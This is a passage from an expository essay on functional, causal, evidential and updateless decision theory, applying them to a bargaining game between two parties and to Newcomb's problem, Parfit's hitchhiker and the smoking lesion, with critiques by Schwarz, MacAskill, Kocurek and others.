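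- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value on the supposition after the bar.
- *P* is the agent's probability distribution. For an FDT agent, it also covers what various mathematical functions return.
- *G* is a graph whose arrows show which variables change when another one does. A CDT agent's arrows represent causes, and an FDT agent's also represent logical and mathematical dependence.
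- "do" sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in *G*, and leaves the rest alone.
- FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), inside the brackets, is a variable for the output of the agent's own procedure, given its beliefs, graph and observations. The agent need not know its value in advance.

EDT has no "do", because an EDT agent only conditions on its act. A CDT agent intervenes on the physical act, and an FDT agent intervenes one step earlier, on the output of the procedure that produces the act. (FDT also handles observations differently, which matters when one party has already seen what the other did.)

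One of the paper's worked graphs is for Newcomb's problem, which David Lewis showed has the same structure as the twins' dilemma. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. In an FDT agent's graph, arrows run from the output of the procedure to both the act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the act and the contents determine the payoff. Setting the output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, for an expected payoff of $990,000, while setting it to "both boxes" makes it 99% likely to be empty, for an expected $11,000. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which has no arrow to the prediction, so the chance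 that the box is full is the same either way and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead.

Replacing the prediction with the twin's act adapts this graph to the twins. Arrows then run from the shared procedure to each twin's choice, and no arrow connects the two choices.

FDT and EDT agree about the twins but disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a hypothetical lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also causes cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because nothing in her graph leads from her decision procedure to the lesion.

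Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this problem is badly confused, because the agent must be ignorant of her own desires, and they offer cleaner ones. In one, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she must spend $1,000 on a check-up. An EDT agent who is nearly sure that she will take the $1 must regard taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. FDT and CDT agents ignore this correlation and take the $100.

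### How much dependence does the button game require?

Under the deal from the back room, A always gives and B gives with probability 8/9. The two are not perfect copies, so the output of A's procedure may make B's compliance more likely without guaranteeing it. Let *k* be the probability that the other party keeps the deal if one's own procedure outputs "keep", and *b* the same probability if one's own procedure outputs "break". The difference *D* = *k* − *b* measures how much the other party's conduct depends on what one's own procedure outputs.

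If A keeps the deal, it gets 8/3 when B also keeps it and 0 when B doesn't. If A breaks it, it gets 11/3 or 1. Therefore:

- keeping is worth (8/3)*k* to A
- breaking is worth 1 + (8/3)*b* to A

Keeping is better when (8/3)*D* is greater than 1, which means that *D* must exceed 3/8. For B, the calculation is:

- keeping is worth 1/9 + 2*k*
- breaking is worth 1 + 2*b*

Keeping the bargain is better when 2*D* is greater than 8/9, or *D* is greater than 4/9. In general, *D* must exceed the ratio of what a party gains by breaking the bargain to what it gains from the other's compliance.

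An EDT agent uses the same thresholds but compares them with a different gap. Suppose, as before, that B is 50 percentage points more likely to keep the deal if A keeps it. Part of this correlation might be due to a good lunch that put both in an obliging mood. If only 30 points reflect the way they both reason, *D* is 0.3, and an FDT agent in A's place would break the deal. An EDT agent would keep it, because it counts all 50 points.

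The dollar amounts in the twins' dilemma make cooperation look easier than it usually is. Defecting gains a twin $1,000, and the other twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000, so *D* need only exceed 0.001. The threshold in the button game is several hundred times as high.

Under the standard theory, no other bargain would have helped A and B, but under FDT the terms matter. If A agrees to give with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, A gains *p* by breaking the deal, and B's compliance is worth 3*q* to A. A's threshold is therefore *p*/(3*q*), and by the same reasoning B's is *q*/(2*p*).

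| Deal | Threshold for A | Threshold for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both always give (Nash) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A always gives, B gives 8/9 of the time (Kalai and Smorodinsky) | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| A always gives, B gives about 82% of the time | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The two thresholds always multiply to 1/6, so any change of terms that makes the deal easier for one party to keep makes it harder for the other. If *D* is the same for both parties, they will both keep some deal only if *D* is greater than the square root of 1/6, or about 0.41. At *D* = 0.42, they could keep the deal in the last row but not the one they made.

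Under FDT, the promise itself gives A no reason to keep the bargain. A has a reason only if B's compliance depends on A's decision procedure. If B is a CDT agent who will take regardless, *D* is zero and A takes too. *D* is also zero if B would keep any promise to anyone, and A would then exploit B, much as Gauthier's constrained maximiser would on MacIntosh's harsher reading.

### Superrationality and dependency equilibria

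The idea that players who reason alike should cooperate in a game played only once is older than FDT. In *Scientific American* in 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a way of reasoning about symmetrical games that he called "superrationality". A superrational player assumes that the others are superrational too, and that they will all choose the same action because only one is correct. The player therefore compares only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, and in a prisoner's dilemma the best of these is mutual cooperation.

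FDT reaches the same result for perfect twins. But Hofstadter's argument assumes that the problem is symmetrical and that all the players reason this way, and it doesn't cover someone who is only partly like oneself. *D* can take any value, and the rule applies to A and B even though their payoffs differ.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among their forerunners, changed the idea of an equilibrium instead. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, but Spohn's dependency equilibrium allows their choices to be correlated. It is a joint probability distribution over all the players' acts. Each act with positive probability must have an expected utility, conditional on performing it, at least as high as that of the player's other acts. This conditional value is undefined for an act with probability zero, so Spohn used distributions that give every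 act a positive probability and converge to the one in question.

Both parties keeping the deal in the button game is an equilibrium of this kind. Suppose breaches are rare and A and B nearly always commit them together. If A keeps the deal, B almost certainly keeps it too, so keeping is worth nearly 8/3 to A. If A breaks it, B has almost certainly broken it as well, so breaking is worth about 1. For B, keeping is worth nearly 19/9 and breaking is worth about 1. As breaches become rarer, the distribution approaches one in which both parties always keep the deal.

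Mutual breach is also a dependency equilibrium, for example when the two choices are independent. The concept shows that rational players could cooperate in a single play, but it doesn't determine whether they will or explain where the correlation between them would come from. FDT gives A a definite answer, provided A already has a graph that fixes *D*. Most criticism of FDT concerns where that graph comes from.

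### Supposing that a function gives an output it cannot give

To compare keeping with breaking, A has to suppose that its procedure outputs each of them in turn. But what a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If A's procedure returns "keep", it is impossible for it to return "break", just as it is impossible for 6288 and 1048 to have a different sum. Philosophers call a conditional that supposes something impossible a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such conditionals, and they consider this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their rule takes the graph *G* as given, and how to construct it is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

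They maintain that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction of its action would change if its decision procedure gave a different output. People seem to do this well enough when they notice someone is predicting their behavior.

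The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal that rejected it, drew a different lesson from mathematics in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction, and conclude that the supposition was false. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On this model, if A's procedure actually returns "keep", then it is true that B would have broken the deal if the procedure had returned "break", and equally true that B would have kept it, so A cannot use these suppositions to compare the two options. The moral philosopher William MacAskill also doubts that such suppositions give the results FDT needs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he argued that the laws of nature rest on mathematics, so a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would be radically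 unlike ours and might not even contain atoms.

The comparison with unproved conjectures helps Yudkowsky and Soares in one way, because neither supposition is absurd from A's point of view while A is still deliberating and doesn't know what its procedure will return. This suggests treating the output as uncertain. A could ask how likely B would be to keep the deal if A learned that its procedure returns "keep", and how likely if A learned that it returns "break". Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some of FDT's supporters hope for an evidential version along these lines.

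*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why this would undo the theory. Suppose a gene correlates with taking both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. An agent who learns that its procedure returns "one box" then has evidence that it lacks the gene and that the box is full. If it relies on such evidence, it will take one box. It will also refuse to smoke in the lesion problem, which is the mistake FDT was meant to avoid.

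Counting only the evidence that an agent's procedure provides about other procedures would exclude the lesion, which isn't a procedure, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the lesion is harmless by itself, but a separate algorithm checks for it and damages the health of anyone who has it. The agent's output is now evidence about that algorithm's output, so the agent again refuses to smoke. FDT therefore needs a kind of dependence between functions that involves more than one output being evidence about another. The post's author sees no prospect of an account of this dependence.

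Schwarz also worries that an agent who supposes its procedure returns something impossible will have beliefs that violate the ordinary laws of probability. The agent should presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. The expected utilities calculated from those beliefs would then be suspect.

Kocurek (2024) makes the most developed attempt at repair in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, though he himself favours CDT. He points out that "the agent's decision algorithm" can be understood in two ways. If it names the function the agent actually uses, supposing a different output is supposing something impossible. But it can also refer to whichever function the agent happens to use, just as "the winner" refers to different people depending on who wins. A could easily have used a function that returns "break",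 so on this reading we can suppose that A's algorithm returns "break" without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent should suppose itself to be the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. Kocurek thinks the second reading fits nearly all humans, because they don't know which function they use. It may not fit an artificial agent that can inspect its own source code.

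This reading suits Newcomb's problem better than a bargain between twins. Newcomb's predictor has studied the agent, so if the agent had used another function, the predictor would probably have noticed and predicted accordingly. But B has not studied A, so if A had used another function, B would presumably have kept using its own, and *D* would be zero unless whatever changed A would also have changed B. Yudkowsky and Soares found a related difficulty with an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different function. The agent must also imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function behaves as if that function had changed, which brings back the original problem.

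For agents who do know their own function, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. Someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 imagines using the symbols differently, so nothing impossible has to happen in the world. He shows that the agent's beliefs can then still obey the laws of probability, as long as we distinguish the agent's use of words like "not" and "and" from the theorist's. But the symbols could change in countless ways, and Kocurek leaves context to determine which changes are reasonable. He grants that the problem "lingers" to that extent.

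*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post on the same problem, lists several ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might have an exception for just these two numbers, the symbol 1048 might refer to another number, or the two sides of the equation might use different bases. One could interpret the supposition that FDT gives a different output in just as many ways, and these interpretations may imply different changes elsewhere.

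The post tentatively suggests using the contradictions to choose an output. If supposing an output leads to a contradiction, FDT doesn't recommend it, so one could rule out every such output and choose what is left. Even if one could do this, it would at best identify what A's procedure returns. It would not show that keeping the deal has better results than breaking it, which was supposed to be A's reason to keep it.

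Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has the same trouble. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one act, but a CDT agent still has to imagine performing the others. According to them, it must also imagine its act changing while the function that produces the act stays the same. Schwarz, whom *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* quotes on this point, denies that CDT requires this. When we ask what would happen if someone took one box, he says, we naturally imagine that her decision function returned "one box", which is not impossible. He adds that the detailed versions of CDT don't rely on impossible suppositions when they evaluate ordinary options. If he is right, only FDT has this trouble.

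### When do two parties run the same function?

Even if someone solves the problem of impossible suppositions, A still needs to know whether B's choice depends on the function that A uses. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He describes a foreign calculator that is just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, they run the same algorithm. The foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases, so whether the two run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them, and MacAskill sees no privileged interpretation.

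This example alone may not be a serious objection. On either interpretation, both displays depend on the sum of the same two numbers, and A only needs B's choice to depend on a shared computation in the same way. MacAskill's further point is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's steps, and such mappings are easy to find. Some process in the American economy might happen to match the steps of A's reasoning. A would then have to consider how the economy would differ if A's procedure returned "break", although this is irrelevant to whether A should keep a bargain with B.

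An agent's procedure also has to resemble the other party's closely enough, and FDT has no measure of resemblance. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe a twin who runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and they reason as if the two outputs must match. They concede that a full statement of FDT will need a theory of similarity between algorithms. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives the example of an agent's brother, who resembles the agent in some ways and not in others. Nothing seems to determine what the brother's function would return if the agent's function returned something it can't. A commenter on the LessWrong post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that unless this problem is solved, even with a theory of impossible suppositions, FDT would reliably cooperate only with exact copies of itself.

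The difficulty is greater in the button game because the game is asymmetric. The twins face the same choice with the same payoffs, so they feed the same input into the same function. A and B have different payoffs and roles, so even if both follow FDT perfectly, their decisions are the function's outputs for two different inputs. Schwarz asks whether, when we suppose that FDT returns something different for one problem, we may hold fixed what it returns for another. If we may, then supposing that A's procedure returns "break" changes nothing about B, and *D* is zero. Otherwise, it is unclear which of the function's other outputs should also change. The agreement might help by giving both parties the same decision problem, namely whether to keep this deal with someone who reasons as they do. But the formula does not require A and B to frame their decisions this way.

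We can predict many people who don't reason anything like we do. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She can do better than chance without simulating anyone, and FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes here, as CDT does. MacAskill objects that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions. He also imagines a series of cases, from a predictor who relies on a simple physical sign of what people will do to one who models their reasoning. Somewhere in the series, FDT must switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, and it is hard to believe that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

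A defender of FDT could reply that dependence comes in degrees. If *D* rises gradually along the series, the recommendation still switches at some point, but the two options are equally good there, so little is at stake. Every theory that compares expected utilities has such switches. But this reply works only if FDT can measure degrees of dependence, which it can't yet do. If dependence is all or nothing, the value of keeping a bargain jumps when the recommendation switches.

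*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* sharpens the objection by comparing two predictors who always make the same predictions, one by looking at a gene and the other by running a simulation. FDT recommends taking both boxes with the first and one box with the second. Suppose that A can bargain with either of two partners, whose choices match A's equally often. The first reasons as A does, while the second merely comes from a town whose people happen to choose as A's people do. FDT gives A a reason to keep a bargain only with the first partner. Its defenders can accept this, because the second partner would have acted in the same way whatever A's decision procedure returned. But they still need to explain why the first partner would have acted differently if A's procedure had returned something else.

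## Why would an agent pay after the other side has already performed?

When A and B press their buttons at the same time, A doesn't know what B has done, so an FDT agent in A's place can suppose that B's choice would vary with its own. In the sequential game, B has seen A give and already has the 2 when it chooses. If B's reason to keep the deal is that A's conduct depends on how B decides, that reason no longer seems to apply.

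Decision theorists usually discuss this problem using a story from Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Suppose the driver believes her and takes her to the city. Should she pay?

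A CDT agent won't pay, because she is already safe and paying would only cost her $1,000. An EDT agent won't either, because she already knows that the driver has rescued her. For the same reason, an EDT agent in B's place wouldn't keep the deal once A had given. Both agents can foresee in the desert that they won't pay, so neither can honestly say that she will. If either says it anyway, the driver detects the lie and leaves her to die, unless the driver makes one of her rare mistakes.

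Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, casts the psychologist Paul Ekman, an expert on facial expressions, as the driver. Ekman may ask whether the agent has thought it through, or is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will think another in the city. What she would decide in the city therefore determines both whether she pays and what she can't help knowing about herself in the desert, which shows in her face. Yudkowsky adds that this driver has an understandable motive, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem. That makes the story much closer to an ordinary bargain.

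Under Gauthier's revised theory, the agent should pay because she gave a sincere assurance and is better off keeping it than if she had never given it. Under updateless decision theory, she should pay whatever she said or intended, because the driver's help depended on what she would do in the city.

### The policy that looks best beforehand

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* credits the theory to Wei Dai. Under this theory, the best agent is the one with the best policy, judged by its prior beliefs (the probabilities it assigned before making its present observations). The agent finds that policy and performs the act it prescribes for what the agent now observes.

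McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement. For every policy *f*, the agent calculates:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The sum covers every possible history *E* of the world. *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows policy *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the history's utility. The agent chooses the policy *g* that gives the highest total, and when it observes *X*, it does *g*(*X*). Since the calculation doesn't depend on *X*, the agent could work out *g* once, before observing anything.

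The only observation that matters for the hitchhiker is finding herself in the city, so she has two policies to compare, paying once she is there or not paying. Assume that the driver mistakenly leaves behind 1% of those who would pay and rescues 1% of those who wouldn't.

| Policy | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver makes a mistake (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
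| Refuse in the city | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

The policy of paying is better by $979,010. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing. A UDT agent still compares the values of the two policies, −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for not paying, so she pays.

A UDT agent can still respond to evidence. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post in which Dai first described the theory, illustrates this with an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. As someone draws the balls one by one, the agent must state the probability that the next one is red, and it earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. A UDT agent looks for the policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. Half of those orders begin with a red ball, and in four-ninths of that half the second ball is red too. Under the best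 policy, the agent therefore states 4/9 after a red first ball, the same probability that an agent that updated on that ball would state.

The two methods agree here because the agent's predictions do not affect which balls come out. In general, a policy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation. Each term is the probability of that observation multiplied by the expected utility of the act the policy assigns to it. If the probabilities are the same under every policy, and each act matters only where the agent performs it, the agent can maximise each term separately, as an updating agent does. The hitchhiker's probabilities, however, depend on her policy. She has a 99% chance of seeing the city if her policy is to pay, and a 1% chance if it is to refuse. An agent who updates on seeing the city before choosing ignores this difference.

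### Two transparent boxes

The same structure appears in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw both boxes full. When CDT and EDT agents see two full boxes, they take both, because they can already see the million and would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000.

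Yudkowsky and Soares call leaving the $1,000 "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes confirms this:

| Hitchhiker | Value | Transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | Sees the million and leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reaches the city and refuses | $0 | Sees the million and takes both | $1,001,000 |
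| Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Sees an empty box and takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full is worth $990,010, and the policy of taking it is worth $11,000. The gap is again $979,010. The problems differ only in that an agent who sees an empty box can still choose whether to take the $1,000, while a hitchhiker left in the desert has no choice to make. The agent has no reason to leave the money in that case.

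Many people nonetheless feel that one should pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this comes from how the stories are told. Newcomb's problem draws attention to the money left behind, while the driver's story draws attention to death in the desert and makes refusing to pay a betrayal of someone who saved your life. Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. Anyone who agrees should also accept that refusing to pay the driver is rational, at least for an agent who cares only about the payoffs.

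An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 because of how she treats observations. A CDT agent who sees the full box conditions on it, so every option she then considers includes a full box. An FDT agent keeps her original probabilities and uses the observation to determine which output of her procedure to vary. If she sees a full box, she asks what would happen if her procedure returned one act or the other for the input "full". If she saw an empty box, she would ask the same about the input "empty".

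Suppose the agent's procedure returns "take both" for the input "full". The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, in which case she would never have received that input. She imagines this even though she can see a million dollars in the box. Similarly, a hitchhiker at the cash machine who imagines refusing to pay must imagine that she probably died in the desert.

### From acts to policies

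An agent can decline to update without choosing a whole policy. Dai's original theory, later known as UDT1 according to *Timeline of decision theory*, chose one act at a time. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats an agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The physical universe is a larger program that runs the agent's program inside it. When the agent receives an input, it considers what would follow from each possible output, given that every part of the universe running its program on that input, or running a logically equivalent program, would receive the same output. The agent chooses the output with the best expected results across all the universes it might be in. It still counts universes that its observations seem to exclude, except those where its output makes no difference.

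This is enough to make the hitchhiker pay. Given the input "in the city", she compares the results of returning "pay" with the results of returning "refuse", and those results include what the driver decides after reading her face.

In February 2010, Dai described a simple problem that his theory couldn't handle. Suppose someone copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. You learn that you are number 1. Each copy must choose left or right without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

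Copy 1 asks what would follow if its program returned "left" for the input "1". This depends on what the program would then return for the input "2", and there are two natural suppositions:

- If "left" for copy 1 implies "left" for copy 2, then by symmetry "right" implies "right". Copy 1 expects nothing whatever it does.
- If "left" for copy 1 implies "right" for copy 2, then by symmetry "right" implies "left". Copy 1 expects $10 whatever it does, so it might as well choose left. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses left, so they get nothing.

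Success looks impossible under the first supposition and certain under the second, but relying on the second leads to failure. An agent could succeed by going left if it happened to believe from the start that copy 2 would go right, but the theory does not provide that belief.

Dai's solution was for the agent to put its input aside and compare complete policies. There are four:

| Act for input 1 | Act for input 2 | Each copy gets |
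|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $0 |
| Right | Right | $0 |
| Left | Right | $10 |
| Right | Left | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in favor of the same policy. Each copy then looks up its own entry in that policy, and each gets $10. McAllister's formula describes this later version, UDT1.1.

The problem remains even without a tie. Suppose the copies would get $20 each if copy 1 went left and copy 2 went right, but only $10 each the other way round. There is a single best policy, but an agent that varies only its output for the input "1" still has no settled view of what the program returns for the input "2". An agent that compares whole policies doesn't need one, because each policy specifies both outputs.

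### Parties with different roles

This is relevant to FDT's difficulty with the button game, where A's and B's choices are outputs for different inputs. If A and B choose among policies, each policy covers both roles. One policy is "always give if you are A, and give with probability 8/9 if you are B".

Dai described his solution as straightforward when all the agents already have the same source code and the same preferences. The copies rank the four policies identically, but A and B don't. Suppose A and B each pick the policy they like best, assuming both will follow it. A picks "take if you are A, give if you are B", expecting to get 4. B picks "give if you are A, take if you are B", expecting to get 3. Each then follows its own policy and takes, so they end up back at the disagreement point with 1 each.

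The agreement might help by picking out one policy for both of them. If their only options were to follow the agreed policy or to take, whichever role they had, both would prefer to follow it, because A would expect 8/3 and B 19/9, instead of 1 each. But UDT doesn't limit them to these two options, and A could also consider a policy on which only B keeps its word.

Dai concluded that reasoning about logical correlations probably can't be relied on to produce a good and fair outcome for agents that want different things, since it can fail even for two copies that want the same thing. He suggested that one might have to specify a fair way of merging the agents' preferences explicitly, and at the same time work out how to get agents to join such a scheme. The bargaining solutions of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky are attempts at the first task. In the button game, then, A and B can coordinate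 on a deal by choosing policies once they have one, but they still need to bargain to reach it.

### Two separate ingredients

FDT and UDT both allow other agents' choices to depend logically on one's own, and both choose without updating on what one has seen. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these two features. It starts from an ordinary causal graph and gives each variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as a policy in problems with a single decision.

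An "updateful" theory evaluates acts given what the agent has observed, while an "updateless" theory evaluates decision rules without conditioning on the observation. Both changes are necessary. An agent that evaluates rules but first conditions on the box being full will still take both boxes, because its choice of rule could only have helped by affecting whether the box was full, and it now treats that as fixed.

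The theories also differ in whether the agent conditions on an option, as in EDT, or imagines a physical or a logical intervention, as in CDT and FDT respectively. This gives six theories, which behave as follows:

| Theory | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Takes both | Cooperates |
| CDT | Takes both | Defects |
| FDT with updating | Takes both | Cooperates |
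| EDT without updating | Leaves the $1,000 | Cooperates |
| CDT without updating | Leaves the $1,000 | Defects |
| FDT | Leaves the $1,000 | Cooperates |

The fifth row shows that an agent can leave the $1,000, or pay the driver, without appealing to logical dependence. The predictor bases the prediction on the agent's decision rule, so a different rule would physically cause a different prediction. The CDT agent only has to evaluate the rule rather than the act and stop conditioning on what she sees. This doesn't help her with her twin, because physically changing her own rule wouldn't change her twin's.

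The same point appears in an exchange in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, about two people who each design a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma. The programs can't see each other's code. Dai thought it reasonable for the two people to defect in such a game, and if so, they should want their programs to defect too. He considered a program that acts as if its creator had written a giant lookup table listing the best output for every possible input. Such a program would do well at problems like the hitchhiker's but would defect here. Looking at a choice from an earlier standpoint doesn't produce cooperation if the other party's choice is still independent of one's own from that standpoint.

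The third row of the table seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's account of the hitchhiker. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky holds that a follower of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, pays the driver "even without the updateless feature". Yet FDT with updating takes both boxes in an equivalent problem. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as updating. The timeless agent reasons that if its algorithm had returned "refuse" in the city, it would have died in the desert, so when it considers refusing, it sets aside its observation that it is in the city. FDT with updating, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, keeps that observation fixed throughout. An agent that is certain it is in the city can still pay, but only if it is willing to suppose that it would not be there had it decided otherwise.

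Not updating also differs from choosing whole policies. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, as in Dai's original theory, the agent chooses a single act for the present observation, and MacDermott and colleagues warn against mistaking this for updating. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, but they left it out of their paper to keep the exposition simple. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. A bargain between parties in different roles is a likely example.

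MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that EDT without updating is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It gives the same answers in both columns, and an agent can learn the correlations it needs by observing similar agents, whereas nobody can yet say how an agent would discover what depends logically on its decision rule. They find that the two theories seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Using EDT without updating would let A and B avoid the impossible suppositions that are a problem for FDT. But B would then take into account any correlation between its policy and A's conduct, even one unrelated to how either of them reasons.

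### What each version of the button game requires

In the simultaneous game, neither party observes anything before choosing, so updating makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues note that this holds for a twin version of any game where each player makes a single unconditional choice. Each party needs the other's choice to depend strongly enough on its own procedure. If A's and B's different roles count as different inputs, they also need to choose policies rather than acts.

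In the sequential game, A needs neither ingredient, because A moves first and only has to predict B's response. If A expects B to keep the deal after "give", giving is worth 8/3 and taking is worth 1, so even a CDT agent in A's place gives.

B is in the hitchhiker's position. Suppose A can predict B's behavior as accurately as the driver predicts the hitchhiker's, and gives only if it expects B to keep the deal. If B's policy is to keep the deal after A gives, A gives 99% of the time, and B's expected payoff is 0.99 × 19/9 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.10. If B's policy is to take regardless, A gives 1% of the time, and B's expected payoff is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02. So B should keep the deal if it chooses by comparing policies. If it instead conditions on A having given, it compares 19/9 with 3 and takes.

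How A formed its expectation determines whether B also needs logical dependence. If A studied B, perhaps by watching B's face in the back room, then B's policy physically influenced what A expects, and CDT without updating is enough. But A may have learned nothing about B in particular and instead reasoned through the problem as B would. In that case, physically changing B's policy would not have affected A, so B has a reason to keep the deal only if A's expectation depends logically on B's decision procedure.

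| Version of the game | Party | Needs logical dependence? | Needs not to update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | A and B | Yes | No |
| Sequential | A | No | No |
| Sequential, after A has studied B | B | No | Yes |
| Sequential, when A only reasons as B does | B | Yes | Yes |

A should also predict what B would do on seeing that A had given, rather than simply what B will do. Suppose that A gives if and only if it predicts that B will give, and that B's policy is to do the opposite of whatever A does. If A predicts that B will give, A gives and B takes. If A predicts that B will take, A takes and B gives. Either prediction is false, however well A knows B. MacDermott and colleagues describe the same problem in some versions of the transparent boxes, and they avoid it by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule instead of on the decision itself. Predicting B's response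 to A giving avoids the problem here because B's policy always determines that response, and A can act on the prediction without making it false.

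## Is keeping the bargain rational, or was it only useful to be committed to it?

Causal decision theorists can accept the arithmetic of the sequential game. If A predicts B with 99% accuracy, B expects 2.10 with a policy of keeping the deal and 1.02 with a policy of taking. A CDT agent that could choose its policy beforehand would choose to keep. But causal decision theorists deny that this makes it rational for B to press "give" once A has given, just as Gauthier's critics denied that an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the act is rational too. Their three arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes apply equally to paying the driver.

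### Three arguments for paying

The first argument is about precommitment. CDT and EDT agents who knew they would face the transparent boxes would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to predictably act as though one had. Binding oneself takes foresight and may cost money, whereas an FDT agent gets the same result without either.

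This doesn't commit them to acting on every correlation. They describe a CDT agent who is offered the chance to bind herself to take one box in Newcomb's problem, before the prediction is made, and the chance to bind herself not to smoke in the lesion problem. She readily accepts the first offer and rejects the second, because only the first makes a good outcome more likely. B would likewise sign a binding promise if A was going to read it before choosing, but not if A had already pressed a button.

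A causal decision theorist will reply that signing the promise changes what A does, but pressing "give" afterwards changes nothing. On this view, an agent who had no chance to bind herself is unlucky. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) reports that Frank Arntzenius and colleagues concluded in 2004 that such agents suffer because they cannot bind themselves, not because they are irrational.

Greene answers with an analogy. An agent charming enough to talk any driver into rescuing her would also get out of the desert, but nobody would say that the others die for their lack of charm. The driver cares only whether the agent will pay. A CDT agent who would feel so guilty about cheating that paying is best for her gets a lift, even though she is rational by her own theory. David Lewis said that the riches in Newcomb's problem were "reserved for the irrational", which is also wrong on Greene's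 account.

Greene seems right about what the driver responds to, so the agent can't blame her fate on a prejudice against rational people. But this doesn't yet show that she should pay. Greene himself says we can either accept that rationality is sometimes a liability or change the theory of rationality so that it isn't.

In the second argument, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, because she would take only one box if she couldn't see inside them, and the predictor would foresee this. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent would expect to do worse by learning more, when she could always ignore what she learned.

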